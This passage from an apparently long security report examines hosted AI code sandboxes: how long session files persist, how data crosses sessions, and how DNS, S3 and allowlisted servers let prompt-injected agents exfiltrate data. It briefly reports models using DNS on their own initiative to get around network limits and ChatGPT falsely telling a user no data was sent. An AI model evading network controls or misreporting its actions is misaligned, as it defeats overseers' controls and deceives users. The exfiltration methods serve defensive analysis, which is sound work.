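AWS also sells AgentCore Runtime, which runs whole agents and lets a session outlast its machine. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the service shuts down an idle session's microVM after 15 minutes by default but continues to accept the session's ID. The next request starts a new microVM, whose disk is empty unless the customer has set up persistent storage. By contrast, customers cannot restart a stopped session in AWS's Code Interpreter and have to create a new one, according to AWS's *StopCodeInterpreterSession*.

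After a container expires, Anthropic and OpenAI reject requests that use its ID, so the application can detect that the files are gone. Azure instead creates an empty session under the same identifier, so the bookkeeper's application might not detect the loss until a script fails to find the spreadsheet.

An application can also lose files long before they expire. Anthropic sometimes pauses a long task, which the application can then continue with another request. If that request leaves out the container's ID, Claude continues in a new container without the files it made before the pause.

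Some applications give Claude both a sandbox and a tool for running code on the customer's own machines. Claude then sometimes acts as if files and variables in one environment were available in the other. Anthropic advises developers to explain in their instructions that the two are separate.

### A file written at 9:00

Suppose the bookkeeper's script creates a file of department averages at 9:00 a.m. in a sandbox that has just started, and nobody uses the sandbox again. Every service uses its default settings, except that Azure's idle limit is five minutes, as in an example in Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps (preview)*.

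| Service | 9:06 a.m. | 9:25 a.m. | 11:00 a.m. | 31 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In a checkpoint | In a checkpoint | In a checkpoint | Expired |
| OpenAI, Code Interpreter | Live | Discarded after 9:20 | Gone | Gone |
| OpenAI, agent sandboxes | Live | Live | Live if keep-alives continue, otherwise possibly deleted | Same as at 11:00 |
| AWS | Live | Gone since 9:15 | Gone | Gone |
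| Microsoft | Gone since about 9:05 | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Google | No documented way back | No documented way back | No documented way back | No documented way back |

At 9:25, the bookkeeper can still retrieve the averages from Anthropic but not from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, because OpenAI keeps only the expired container's metadata, such as its name and creation time.

Any operation on an OpenAI container, even a request for information about it, restarts its 20-minute timer. If the bookkeeper's application checked the container at 9:15, the file would last until 9:35. OpenAI states no overall limit, so an application that checked every few minutes might keep the salary file there indefinitely, even if nobody had decided to keep it.

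Anthropic's 30-day period starts when the container is created, and using the container on day 29 does not extend it. Anthropic's responses include an expiry time for a shorter, rolling period, so developers who rely on it could easily think the salaries disappear much earlier than they do.

On AWS, a customer who chose the eight-hour maximum would still have the file at 11:00 a.m. It would disappear at 5:00 p.m., even if a script were using it.

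With Google's code execution, the model can continue the conversation in a later request, but Google documents no ID for returning to the same sandbox. Output files come back in the response, so the application can save them immediately. If it does not, the model would have to run the calculation again.

### Why customers want a sandbox to last

Rebuilding a sandbox takes time. *Persist session state with filesystem configuration and execute shell commands*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, describes a coding agent that spends twenty minutes creating folders, installing software and setting up a project. While the developer is at lunch, the provider shuts down the idle machine, and the agent has to start again.

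Persistence also means the model doesn't have to keep everything in its context, the text it can consider at one time. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* gives large document collections and work that an agent must resume later as reasons to provide a lasting workspace. For example, a folder of 10,000 invoices could stay on the sandbox's disk while the model opened only those it needed.

Providers are offering longer sessions for agents than for simple calculations. Google's *Environments in managed agents* describes sandboxes whose files and installed software remain available between requests. According to the software developer Schmalbach, Google saves and stops the machine after 15 idle minutes. Google keeps an inactive sandbox for seven days. Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* describes a similar service with the same 15-minute idle period and sessions that can last up to 30 days.

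Letting the customer restore a sandbox for 30 days creates a security risk and conflicts with Trail of Bits' advice to give an agent a fresh environment for each use. A model or an attacker could save partial results and continue the next day, which makes a time limit on each run much less useful.

Some providers also favor short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI recommends treating Code Interpreter containers as temporary and storing all related data on the customer's own systems. Microsoft suggests ending a session after at most 15 minutes of inactivity, in case someone has lost a device or left it unattended.

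The bookkeeper could follow this advice by saving the spreadsheet outside Monday's sandbox and loading it into a fresh one on Tuesday. The new sandbox wouldn't contain any background program or altered software from Monday, but a prompt injection hidden in the spreadsheet would still be there.

### Who can reopen a session, and what deletion promises

| Service | Who can return to the session | What the provider promises about deletion |
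|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A caller in the same workspace with the container's ID | It keeps container data for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, Code Interpreter | A caller with the container's ID, until expiry | It discards the data, which is then "not recoverable" |
| OpenAI, agent sandboxes | A caller with the session's ID, while the sandbox exists | The session leaves the API, but physical cleanup may take longer |
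| AWS | A caller with the session's ID, until the session stops | It ends the microVM and "sanitizes" its memory |
| Microsoft | A caller with a valid token for the pool and the session's identifier | It destroys the session after the idle limit |
| Google | No documented way back | None stated |

An Anthropic workspace is a division of a customer's account. If the bookkeeping firm runs its whole application in one workspace, Anthropic's check does not distinguish the bookkeeper from a colleague, so the application has to record which container belongs to each person.

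Azure also makes the customer responsible for keeping users out of each other's sessions. One access token works for every session in a pool, so Microsoft tells developers never to give the token to users. The application must also control the session identifiers, since a user who could choose one might open somebody else's session.

Microsoft gives inconsistent instructions on identifiers. It recommends random values that nobody can guess, but also suggests using a person's user ID, which may be easy to guess. It advises against exposing identifiers in web addresses, but the service's own requests include them there. The token still protects a session from outsiders, so these weaknesses matter mainly when the application passes on an identifier without checking who sent it.

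AWS says that AgentCore Runtime does not enforce which user belongs to which session. Microsoft's hosted agents add an "isolation key" that restricts a caller to sessions with the same key. By default, Microsoft derives the key from the caller's login. If a customer chooses to supply the key instead, Microsoft does not check that it belongs to the right person. A mistake in the customer's application could expose the salaries to a colleague even if the boundary between sandboxes worked.

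The deletion promises also vary in strength. For Code Interpreter, OpenAI says the data is deleted from its systems and cannot be recovered. Customers can also delete a container, or one file in it, before it expires, according to OpenAI's *Containers*. For the newer agent sandboxes, OpenAI promises only that a deleted session will disappear from the API, the interface through which applications use the service, and sets no deadline for the physical cleanup. Anthropic's documentation for its tool describes no way to delete a container early.

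AWS makes the broadest claim, saying that ending the microVM and clearing its memory eliminates "any risk of cross-session data leakage". That is overstated. Clearing memory can prevent a session from reading what the previous one left behind, but it cannot stop a leak between two sessions running at the same time on a shared processor.

A customer can test some of these statements by sending an old container ID on day 31 to see whether Anthropic still accepts it, or by listing the files in a restored sandbox to see which survived. Neither test would show whether the provider had erased the underlying disks and backups. Researchers such as Park have examined live sandboxes from the inside, but their work does not show this either.

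No outside researcher appears to have published a test of what remains on these providers' systems after a session ends. OpenAI's claim that the data is unrecoverable, AWS's clearing of memory, Anthropic's 30-day limit and Microsoft's destruction of idle sessions are supported only by the providers' own statements. Those statements may well be true, but a customer with very sensitive files should plan for the possibility that some data remains longer than promised.

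### Copies outside the sandbox

When the bookkeeper uploads the spreadsheet through Anthropic's Files API, Anthropic stores the upload separately and puts a copy in the sandbox. Only that copy is deleted when the sandbox expires. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the stored file remains until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer set. The same is true of charts and other files that Claude places in the output folder. If the script had saved the averages from 9:00 in that folder, they would still be available on day 31.

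A downloaded chart may differ slightly from the one in the sandbox because Anthropic adds a signed label to many image, video and audio files. The label states that Claude provided the file and may have created or changed it. It adds a few kilobytes to the download but does not change the visible content.

OpenAI's agent sandboxes keep outputs in a similar way. When the agent finishes a turn, OpenAI publishes a fixed copy, called an artifact, of each file in the output folder. According to OpenAI's *Files and artifacts*, artifacts remain available after the sandbox expires. If the bookkeeper corrects a salary and asks for a new report, the corrected version becomes a second artifact and the first doesn't change. Deleting an artifact doesn't delete the file in the sandbox, so removing the salaries means deleting both the artifacts and the file. OpenAI tells customers to download anything they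 need before they delete the session.

The conversation also keeps a copy of whatever the script prints, such as the average salary in each department, because the output returns to the model as text. Anthropic says in *How long do you store my organization's data?* that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal requirements, enforcement of its usage policy and services where the customer controls retention, such as the Files API.

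Some Anthropic customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the company does not store prompts or responses after it has replied. The agreement does not cover code execution. The API may still accept a code execution request from these customers, in which case Anthropic keeps the container's data for up to 30 days. For organizations that handle US health records under a separate arrangement, the API rejects such requests with an error, which better protects them from mistakes. The zero-retention agreement also does not cover stored uploads, because Anthropic must keep them so that later conversations and the code execution tool can use them.

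A customer can lose zero-retention coverage without asking for a sandbox. Newer versions of Claude's web search use code execution by default to filter results, and the zero-retention agreement doesn't cover those searches unless the customer turns the filtering off.

Logs can outlast everything else. AWS's Code Interpreter can record activity in CloudTrail, AWS's logging service. Azure's code interpreter sessions do not send logs to Microsoft's log-analysis service, and Microsoft suggests that customers who need to trace inputs and responses record them in their own applications. A firm that does so may keep the salaries in its logs long after Azure has destroyed the session.

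Anthropic also keeps transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions run on employees' computers, and organizations can retrieve them through its Compliance API. It stores them for six years unless the organization has set a different period. If Claude printed the salaries during such a session, the transcript could still contain them years after the bookkeeper deleted the spreadsheet.

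## How data can cross between sessions that should be separate

If a sandbox keeps the bookkeeper's salary file until tomorrow, the file is also available to anyone else who can get into that sandbox. Data can cross between sessions even when each has a separate machine. Researchers and cloud companies have documented four routes, which differ in who could be affected.

| What is shared | Who could see or change the salaries |
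|---|---|
| One sandbox | Another app the bookkeeper uses, or another user of the same application |
| One session, used for several tasks | An attacker whose program is still running from an earlier task |
| One saved machine, restored many times | Another session of the same customer, or another customer if the provider uses the same copy for both |
| One processor | Another customer on the same host |

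### Custom GPTs in one sandbox

In November 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that custom GPTs shared a sandbox. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, with its own instructions and sometimes reference files. Its creator can publish it for others to use. Each ChatGPT user had one Code Interpreter sandbox, and every custom GPT the user opened ran its code there.

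In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a 2024 blog post, Rehberger describes a test in which a custom GPT in a new conversation could see and overwrite a file uploaded in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. If a bookkeeper had uploaded salaries to ChatGPT and then tried a stranger's invoice-formatting GPT, that GPT could have accessed the salaries while following the stranger's instructions.

GPT creators were also at risk, because when a GPT used Code Interpreter, ChatGPT copied the GPT's reference files into the shared sandbox, where the user's other GPTs could read them.

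The test showed that a GPT could access the files, but it didn't show that the GPT's creator could collect them. The sandbox had no internet access, so the data would have had to leave another way, perhaps through an outside service connected to the GPT, though no such connection was needed to overwrite a file.

The developer who said in 2023 that overlapping files had no security impact was describing the same one-sandbox-per-user design. That view was easier to defend when only the user gave ChatGPT instructions, before custom GPTs added instructions written by strangers.

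OpenAI confirmed that this was a security problem but did not answer Rehberger's later questions about progress. Rehberger published the finding more than 90 days after reporting it. By then, OpenAI had turned Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs. OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024, about six months after the report. The files never reached another user's sandbox, so this leak stayed within one person's account.

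### When an application opens the wrong session

Developers who build on a hosted interpreter can recreate this problem by mistake. Suppose an accounting firm runs a chatbot for 40 client companies in a single Anthropic workspace. If the chatbot looks up the wrong container ID, or accepts one from a user's browser without checking it, one client could receive another's salary data.

To Anthropic, a single customer has opened its own container and nothing has crossed between tenants, but the two clients would say that data has crossed between them.

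The application has the same responsibility on Azure. Microsoft states in *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions overview* that an application with one session per user must also verify each user's identity. An agent can connect with an API key instead of an access token, but Microsoft notes that either one gives access to the entire pool.

Some services choose the sandbox automatically, which makes mistakes harder to notice. OpenAI's automatic mode, for example, reuses a container from earlier in the conversation, so an application that copied part of one user's conversation into another's might also give the second conversation access to the first user's files.

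OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many AI models, also derives container IDs from other information in a request. If the developer has not set a session ID, OpenRouter can use the prompt cache key, a label that helps a service reuse earlier work on similar prompts. A developer might sensibly give every user the same cache key because they all receive the same opening instructions. With OpenRouter's default settings, those users would share a container.

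OpenRouter also cuts session IDs longer than 20 characters down to their last 20. If an application put the client's name first and ended every ID with the same long project name, two clients could share a container. OpenRouter documents both rules, and it would still keep workspaces separate. The service is in beta, so the rules may change.

An application can avoid these mistakes by creating a random ID for each session, recording which user owns the session, and checking that record on every request. The provider cannot do this unless the application tells it who each user is.

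### A background program that outlasts its task

An attack can carry over from one task to the next even in a session with only one user. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 study for the security company Trend Micro, Park carried out such an attack in ChatGPT with a program that replaced links. Park explains that code in the sandbox could use all of the operating system's features, including starting a program that kept running after the task ended.

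The program watched the upload folder for Word and Excel files. Park tested it with a Word document containing a link. When the user retrieved the document after working on it, the link led to an address Park had chosen.

Suppose the bookkeeper opens a supplier's spreadsheet at 9:00 a.m. and a prompt injection in it starts such a program. At 11:00, the bookkeeper uploads a harmless payroll memo to the same session. The program can alter the memo without further help from the model, even if the model would by then recognize the injected instruction as malicious. Park notes that an attacker could also vary the program's code each time to make it harder to detect.

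Park describes a deeper form of tampering but does not demonstrate it. Ordinary code could not open the sandbox web server's folder, but Park argues it could change shared Python components the server loaded. It might also interfere with the process that ran the user's Python. Either kind of tampering could affect later results without altering the uploaded files.

Park reports that by December 2024 OpenAI had fixed a different flaw, in which ChatGPT mishandled an error caused by a spreadsheet containing a link. Neither of Park's publications reports a fix for the background program. OpenAI might not consider one necessary, since its bug bounty rules treat running code inside the sandbox as an intended feature.

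Park recommends disabling or restricting background programs, tightening file permissions and checking files for unexpected changes. Banning background programs would suit a service that only averages salaries, but a coding agent often needs to leave a test server running while it works. The bookkeeper could more simply open files from outside the firm in a separate session. The attack affects only later work in the same session, so it does not cross between customers.

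### One saved machine restored many times

Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, warns that when a provider starts sessions from copies of one saved machine, the copies can be too alike. They begin with the same memory and even the same values in the processor's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on.

This can cause separate copies to produce the same "random" values. A program usually produces random values by applying a formula to a stored number, called the state, and then updating the state. Two programs that start with the same state produce the same sequence. Python's basic random-number module keeps its state in the program's memory, so if Python is already running when the provider saves the machine, every copy can inherit that state. A script in another copy might then choose the same password that the bookkeeper's script chose for the salary file.

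A secret key or ID created before the save is an even clearer problem, because every copy has it. AWS's *#snapsafety* (2024) gives the example of several machines changing database records under the same supposedly unique ID. One session could overwrite another's records without either leaving its sandbox. The presentation also mentions copies that share a network address.

An older version of Firecracker's documentation calls it insecure to resume a machine from the same saved state more than once, unless a strong mechanism keeps unique values unique. It distinguishes three cases:

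- The original machine stops for good after the save, and one copy continues. This is safe because each value is still used only once.
- The original does more work after the save, and a copy starts from the saved state. The copy may repeat values that the original has already used, even if the original has since stopped.
- Two copies start from the same saved state. Each may repeat the other's values.

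A provider can safely save the bookkeeper's sandbox overnight and restore it once the next morning. But starting 1,000 customers' sessions from one prepared machine is unsafe unless the provider takes further steps.

*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), which Brooker co-wrote, proposed two such steps. A program could mark memory that contains secrets so that the system erases it when saving the machine. The software that runs the virtual machine could also give each restored copy a new identifier, as a signal to generate fresh random values.

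When Firecracker restores a microVM from a snapshot, it writes a new random identifier into the guest's memory and notifies the guest kernel, according to Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*. The kernel uses the identifier to refresh its random-number generator, and from then on, copies restored from the same snapshot receive different random values. Linux has supported this identifier on many systems since version 5.18.

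A program could still request a random value in the short time before the kernel handles the notification. Since Linux 6.8, the kernel has sent programs a signal when the refresh is complete, so they can wait for it. Firecracker's developers advise operators with older kernels to add fresh random data themselves before any customer code runs. They also recommend attaching a virtual device that supplies random data from the host, and deleting saved random seeds from the disk before taking the snapshot.

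None of this refreshes random-number generators inside other programs, such as Python's `random` module. Firecracker's developers say there is no general solution and advise against using such generators before taking a snapshot. AWS's *Working with snapshots* gives similar advice for Lambda MicroVMs, a service that starts machines from a snapshot of the customer's application. It recommends that customers create IDs and secrets after each machine starts and, if they use the cryptography library OpenSSL, choose a version that AWS has adapted for snapshots.

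The snapshot also needs protection because it contains everything in the machine's memory, possibly including the salaries. The older Firecracker documentation makes the operator responsible for encrypting it. Firecracker's check on the saved machine state detects accidental damage but not deliberate tampering.

These documents describe a hazard that engineers found in their own designs, not a known theft from a customer. With Lambda MicroVMs, the copies come from one customer's application, so duplicate secrets would normally stay with that customer. Different customers could end up with the same secrets if a hosted interpreter started everyone's sessions from the same snapshot without refreshing the random values. Anthropic and OpenAI do not say in their tool documentation whether they start new sandboxes this way.

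### Neighbors on one processor

The remaining route is the processor that separate microVMs share. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and runs those steps early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces, for example in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A neighboring program can sometimes infer data from these traces by timing its own memory operations. This kind of indirect leak is called a side channel, and the best-known attacks of this type are a family called Spectre.

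The danger is greatest when a processor uses simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two programs at once. Turning SMT off stops programs from running on the same core at the same time, but they still take turns on it.

In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (2023), Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues ran known attack programs on a server with an Intel Skylake processor. They got the same results with Firecracker versions 1.0.0 and 1.4.0. In the tests between microVMs, one microVM handled secret data while another tried to read it.

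| Attack | Result between microVMs | What prevented the leak |
|---|---|---|
| One variant of Medusa, which reads data from buffers inside a core | Leaked with kernel protections off | A host setting that clears the buffers; turning off SMT did not help |
| Spectre-PHT | Leaked with AWS's recommended protections on, even when the machines took turns | No tested setting prevented every form |
| Spectre-BTB | Leaked with the recommended protections on | Turning off SMT |
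| Spectre-RSB | No leak | The recommended protections |

The Medusa variant worked between microVMs but not between ordinary programs on the same server, so adding virtual machines created a leak. Most Linux distributions turn on the setting that stops this attack, but AWS's recommendations for Firecracker did not mention that setting. Weissman and colleagues concluded that Firecracker itself provided negligible protection against these attacks. Any protection came from the processor's firmware and from the host and guest kernels.

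The tests favored the attacker in some respects. For the Spectre tests between microVMs, the researchers turned off memory randomization, which normally makes useful addresses hard to find. They also kept older processor firmware, because an update would have disabled a feature some of their other tests needed. A Linux bug that switched off one of the protections probably explains the Spectre-BTB leak. The results show that a microVM alone is not enough to prevent these leaks, but not that an attacker could steal data from AWS's customers.

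AWS told the researchers that additional measures protected its services. It agreed that Firecracker depends on firmware updates and secure operating systems for this protection, and said it would update its recommendations. The setup guide in Firecracker's *docs* now advises operators who run different tenants' code on one host to:

- Turn off SMT. Weissman and colleagues put the cost at up to 30% of a processor's computing power, which is a strong reason for a provider to leave it on. AWS turns it off for Lambda, its service for running short programs.
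- Turn off kernel samepage merging, which saves memory by storing identical data from different machines only once. A neighbor could use it to detect which memory another machine accesses.
- Use memory with protection against Rowhammer, an attack in which repeated access to some memory cells changes the contents of others.
- Install firmware updates and follow the latest Linux guidance on hardware flaws, since researchers keep finding new ones.

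Side channels can also reveal what a neighboring sandbox is doing. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments*, a 2024 study, used changes in processor speed to identify software running in containers inside Firecracker microVMs. The researchers trained a neural network on measurements of standard container images. An attacker using this method might learn that a neighbor was running a database, but not what data it held.

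The strongest evidence that customers are at risk comes from commercial clouds. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues combined two processor weaknesses that cloud companies had considered harmless or already under control. One made the hypervisor load data of the attacker's choice into the cache, and the other let the attacker's virtual machine read it. On Google Cloud, they recovered the private encryption key of a web server running in another virtual machine in an average of 15 hours, despite interference from other work on the host.

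The researchers rented entire servers and attacked only their own virtual machines, with permission from Google and AWS. Both companies confirmed that servers shared by several customers used the same hardware and software, so the attack would have worked there too. On AWS, the attack exposed only non-sensitive host data because AWS's hypervisor prevented it from reaching other customers' memory.

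The researchers notified the companies in May 2025 and published the attack that August. Google and AWS both installed a fix. Google also added a broader defense and paid a reward of over $150,000. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* describes another attack across the boundary between guest and host, reported by a team from ETH Zurich, that could expose encryption keys on several processor designs.

An attack like the one on Google Cloud would be harder from a hosted interpreter. The Google Cloud attack took longer than the eight hours AWS allows for a Code Interpreter session, and it required an older Intel processor and administrator rights in the attacker's own virtual machine. Still, it showed that such attacks can work in real clouds, which were commonly believed to be too noisy.

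### The public record on leaks between customers

There appears to be no public report of a leak between customers of a major hosted interpreter. The custom GPT flaw exposed a user's files only to other GPTs that the same user opened, and Park's attack stayed within one session. Separate runs at OpenAI exchanged messages through a shared software repository, but all of them belonged to OpenAI. The attack on Google Cloud crossed between virtual machines on a general cloud service, not between AI sandboxes.

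This is only modestly reassuring, because a leak could easily go unnoticed. Neither Google's nor AWS's monitoring detected the attacks by Hertogh and colleagues, even though both companies knew about the research. If an application opened the wrong session, the provider's records might show only a normal request from the right customer.

Outside researchers also have difficulty testing hosted interpreters safely. Hertogh and colleagues could rent entire servers to avoid exposing strangers' data, but customers of hosted interpreters usually cannot choose who shares their hardware. In a comparison of five AI sandbox products, *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) covered features such as exposure of the host kernel and the speed of security updates, but excluded side channels and separation between tenants. They assumed that a single organization was running untrusted code on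 its own machines.

A firm that cannot accept this uncertainty can run its sandboxes on hardware it shares with no other customer. This removes the risk from other customers' code running on the same processor, but the firm must still keep its own users' sessions separate.

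## Network paths and cloud credentials that remain open

A bookkeeping firm that runs its sandboxes on its own hardware can still have its salary files stolen over the network. The script that averages the salaries has to read them, and it can send whatever it reads to any machine the sandbox can contact. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) argues that isolation without control over outbound traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". Tuttle wrote this for Vercel, a cloud company that offers a sandbox with its own network firewall, but flaws in several other companies' products support the argument.

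### Three settings for egress

Sandboxes usually have one of three network settings. No egress prevents code from connecting to any outside machine, open egress lets it connect to any public address, and an allowlist lets it connect only to destinations named in advance.

The salary script can run with outbound network access blocked, because it needs only the spreadsheet and the libraries already in the sandbox. An agent that has to copy a code repository or query a database needs some network access, and open egress is the easiest way to provide it. But a prompt injection hidden in the repository could then make the agent upload everything it can read. An allowlist reduces that risk, although somebody has to work out beforehand which destinations the agent will need.

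Providers start their customers off with different settings.

| Service | Egress unless the customer changes it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, code execution tool | None |
| OpenAI, Python sandbox in ChatGPT | No direct connections |
| Anthropic, Claude Cowork | Allowlist |
| OpenAI, agent sandboxes | Open |
| AWS, built-in Code Interpreter | "The most restrictive options" |
| AWS, Code Interpreter that a customer creates | No default |

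The description of AWS's built-in interpreter comes from AWS's *Resource management*. Customers who create their own interpreter must choose a network mode, according to AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration*. A developer who moves from Anthropic's tool to OpenAI's agent sandboxes and keeps the default settings goes from no network access to full access.

OpenAI lets customers replace open egress with an allowlist of up to 100 exact host names. If a permitted site redirects a request to another site, that site needs its own entry. Customers can also save a network policy in a template, and anyone who starts a session from that template can tighten the policy but not loosen it. Some add-on tools currently work only with open egress, so a customer who needs one has to give up the allowlist.

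Tuttle suggests opening a sandbox's network while trusted setup commands install software, then closing it before any generated code runs. The bookkeeper's application could install a charting library this way and load the salaries only after the network closes.

### How a name lookup can carry information

A sandbox that blocks web connections may still let programs reach outside servers through DNS. To look up a site's address, a program asks a DNS server called a resolver, which the cloud company usually runs. If the resolver does not have the answer, it passes the question along until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, and the answer comes back the same way.

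The owner of a domain can therefore see which names people look up within it. If the owner is an attacker, malicious code can send them data by encoding it in the names it looks up, and they can send data back in the answers. The code contacts only the resolver, which the provider trusts, and never connects to the attacker's server. Security engineers call this DNS tunneling. It can carry only a little data at a time, but that is enough for a password or a short list of salaries. Models have also used DNS on their own initiative to get around network limits.

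Providers often leave DNS on because software has to look up the names of permitted services. They can close most of the gap by having the resolver answer only for names on the allowlist. Vercel's firewall applies the same rules to lookups as to connections, according to Tuttle.

### The open route in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's Python sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections, but until February 2026 it still looked up external domain names, according to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). OpenAI had described the sandbox as unable to make direct outbound requests, which was true but did not cover these lookups.

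In Check Point's demonstration, the leak began when a user pasted a malicious prompt into a conversation. People often copy prompts from websites that promise better results, and Check Point suggests that an attacker could present the malicious prompt as a trick for unlocking paid features. Once the user had pasted it, every later message could leak. The attacker could also have the model select what to send, such as a summary of a long contract instead of the whole document.

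A custom GPT could carry the malicious instructions itself, so the user only had to open it. Check Point built one that acted as a personal doctor. The test user uploaded lab results that included a patient's name, then described some symptoms. Check Point's server received the name and the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not.

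Before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, ChatGPT normally shows the user the destination and the data and requires approval. In this case, no approval request appeared. According to Check Point, the model treated the sandbox as unable to send data out, so it did not classify the activity as a transfer.

In 2023, Rehberger found that a custom GPT could read certain files. A DNS route like this could have let the GPT send those files to its creator, but nobody has shown that DNS was open in ChatGPT's sandbox at the time.

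Check Point Research also used the route in reverse, sending commands into the sandbox to control it remotely. Those commands did not pass through the model, so its refusals offered no protection. The researchers do not report reaching the host or another customer's session.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026, and Check Point published its findings on March 30.

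### AWS's "Sandbox" mode

AWS took longer to address the same weakness and for several months refused to fix it. Its AgentCore Code Interpreter has three network modes. Public mode allows unrestricted outbound network access. VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer controls. AWS originally advertised the third, Sandbox mode, as offering "complete isolation with no external access".

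BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes how Kinnaird McQuade, a researcher at the security company, told AWS on September 1, 2025 that code in Sandbox mode could still look up outside domain names. AWS reproduced the finding within three days. It asked for a fuller demonstration, and in October McQuade showed that an attacker could use DNS to control the sandbox and copy files from a customer's cloud storage.

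AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but had withdrawn it by November 17, citing "other factors". On December 23, it told BeyondTrust that it would change its description of Sandbox mode instead of fixing the problem. AWS gave the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and sent McQuade a $100 gift card for its merchandise store.

BeyondTrust published the finding on March 16, 2026. AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode needed DNS to reach S3, AWS's file storage service. It recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation.

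Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had also reported the gap in November, on the day AWS told BeyondTrust it had withdrawn its fix. AWS gave Unit 42 similar advice about VPC mode. Unit 42 published its findings on April 7, 2026.

AWS closed the DNS route on April 15, a month after BeyondTrust's publication. The change weakens AWS's earlier explanation. Sandbox mode did need DNS to find S3, but S3 still works now that sandbox mode can't look up every name on the internet.

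Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* that the flaw showed perimeter controls to be "architecturally insufficient" for AI agents that run code. The April fix suggests a narrower problem. AWS had built an incomplete control and was able to close the gap once it decided to, although the fix left another route open.

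### What AWS's network modes permit now

Gebala (2026, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*), a cloud security practitioner, ran the same test code in all three modes on April 26, 2026, 11 days after the fix. Gebala repeated the VPC test after adding AWS's DNS firewall, a separate service that limits which names a private network can look up.

| Mode | Connections that worked | Lookups of outside names |
|---|---|---|
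| Public | Any address | Worked |
| Sandbox | S3 only | Failed |
| VPC, no DNS firewall | Services that the customer had connected | Worked |
| VPC, with DNS firewall | Services that the customer had connected | Failed |

In Sandbox mode, code could look up the names of AWS services but not google.com or github.com. *Global S3*, by Sonrai Security, another cloud security company, also reports that outside lookups no longer work. AWS now describes the mode as having "limited external network access to AWS services" and names S3 as the service code can use.

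Gebala believed that AWS had made the change before Unit 42 published on April 7, and suggested that Unit 42 might have described Public mode. BeyondTrust's timeline dates the fix to April 15 and describes the same behavior in Sandbox mode, which makes that explanation unlikely. The accounts agree on what Sandbox mode permits now.

The result for VPC mode matters more to customers. Gebala's private network had no internet connection, but code in it could still look up outside domain names because it used AWS's resolver, the default for private networks on AWS. Gebala did not set up a server to confirm that data could leave this way, though both earlier attacks depended on the same kind of lookup.

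AWS had told Unit 42 that customers could add the DNS firewall to VPC mode. A customer who switched to VPC mode in March without adding the firewall would still have been exposed to DNS tunneling, the problem they were trying to fix. After April 15, that customer was more exposed than one who had stayed in Sandbox mode.

### When a permitted destination receives the data

Access to S3 is a large opening because AWS customers all over the world use the service. Nigel Sood, a researcher at Sonrai, found that code in Sandbox mode could read and write files in another organization's S3 storage. The code needed no AWS credentials if the owner had made that storage public. A malicious script could therefore send the bookkeeper's salary data to an attacker through S3 alone.

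Sood also used S3 to send commands into the sandbox and receive the results, as McQuade had done with DNS. This was easier than using DNS because S3 is designed for storing and retrieving files.

Sonrai Security does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS intends code in Sandbox mode to use S3 and documents that it can. Sood points out that AWS cannot know which storage each customer needs and that a new restriction might break existing applications. Customers can set the restriction themselves in VPC mode, with a policy that names the storage their code may use. This safer mode takes more work to set up, and a small firm may have no one who knows how.

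Other allowlists have the same problem, because each entry identifies a service where an attacker can also have an account. In 2025, Rehberger reported such a leak in Claude, where the permitted destination was Anthropic's own file service. In the Claude Cowork case, files also went to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic's fix for Cowork checks whose key the request carries, which addresses the weakness more directly than changing the list of allowed addresses would.

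An approved server can also pass data on without its owner's knowledge. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, which the security startup AIR made public on October 12, 2026. The flaw involved digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity. AIR showed that a specially made certificate could make an approved server contact an attacker's server and send it data.

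The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so Vercel's filter had identified the destination correctly, and the leak is hard to detect from the sandbox's side. AIR's cofounder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to make a patch. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no evidence of attacks but could not rule them out.

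Two months earlier, Tuttle's list of ways a network boundary can fail had included a trusted package service that becomes a relay, and OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through a package server. An allowlist provides less protection when the servers on it can do more on a visitor's behalf.

### When the filter misreads the destination

Many allowlists use domain names instead of IP addresses, because a service's addresses can change and one address can serve many unrelated sites. Vercel's firewall reads the domain name at the start of a connection, before encryption begins, and compares it with the customer's list. It can also check the IP address.

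A filter like this fails if it parses a name differently from the program that makes the connection, because it can then approve the name while the program connects somewhere else.

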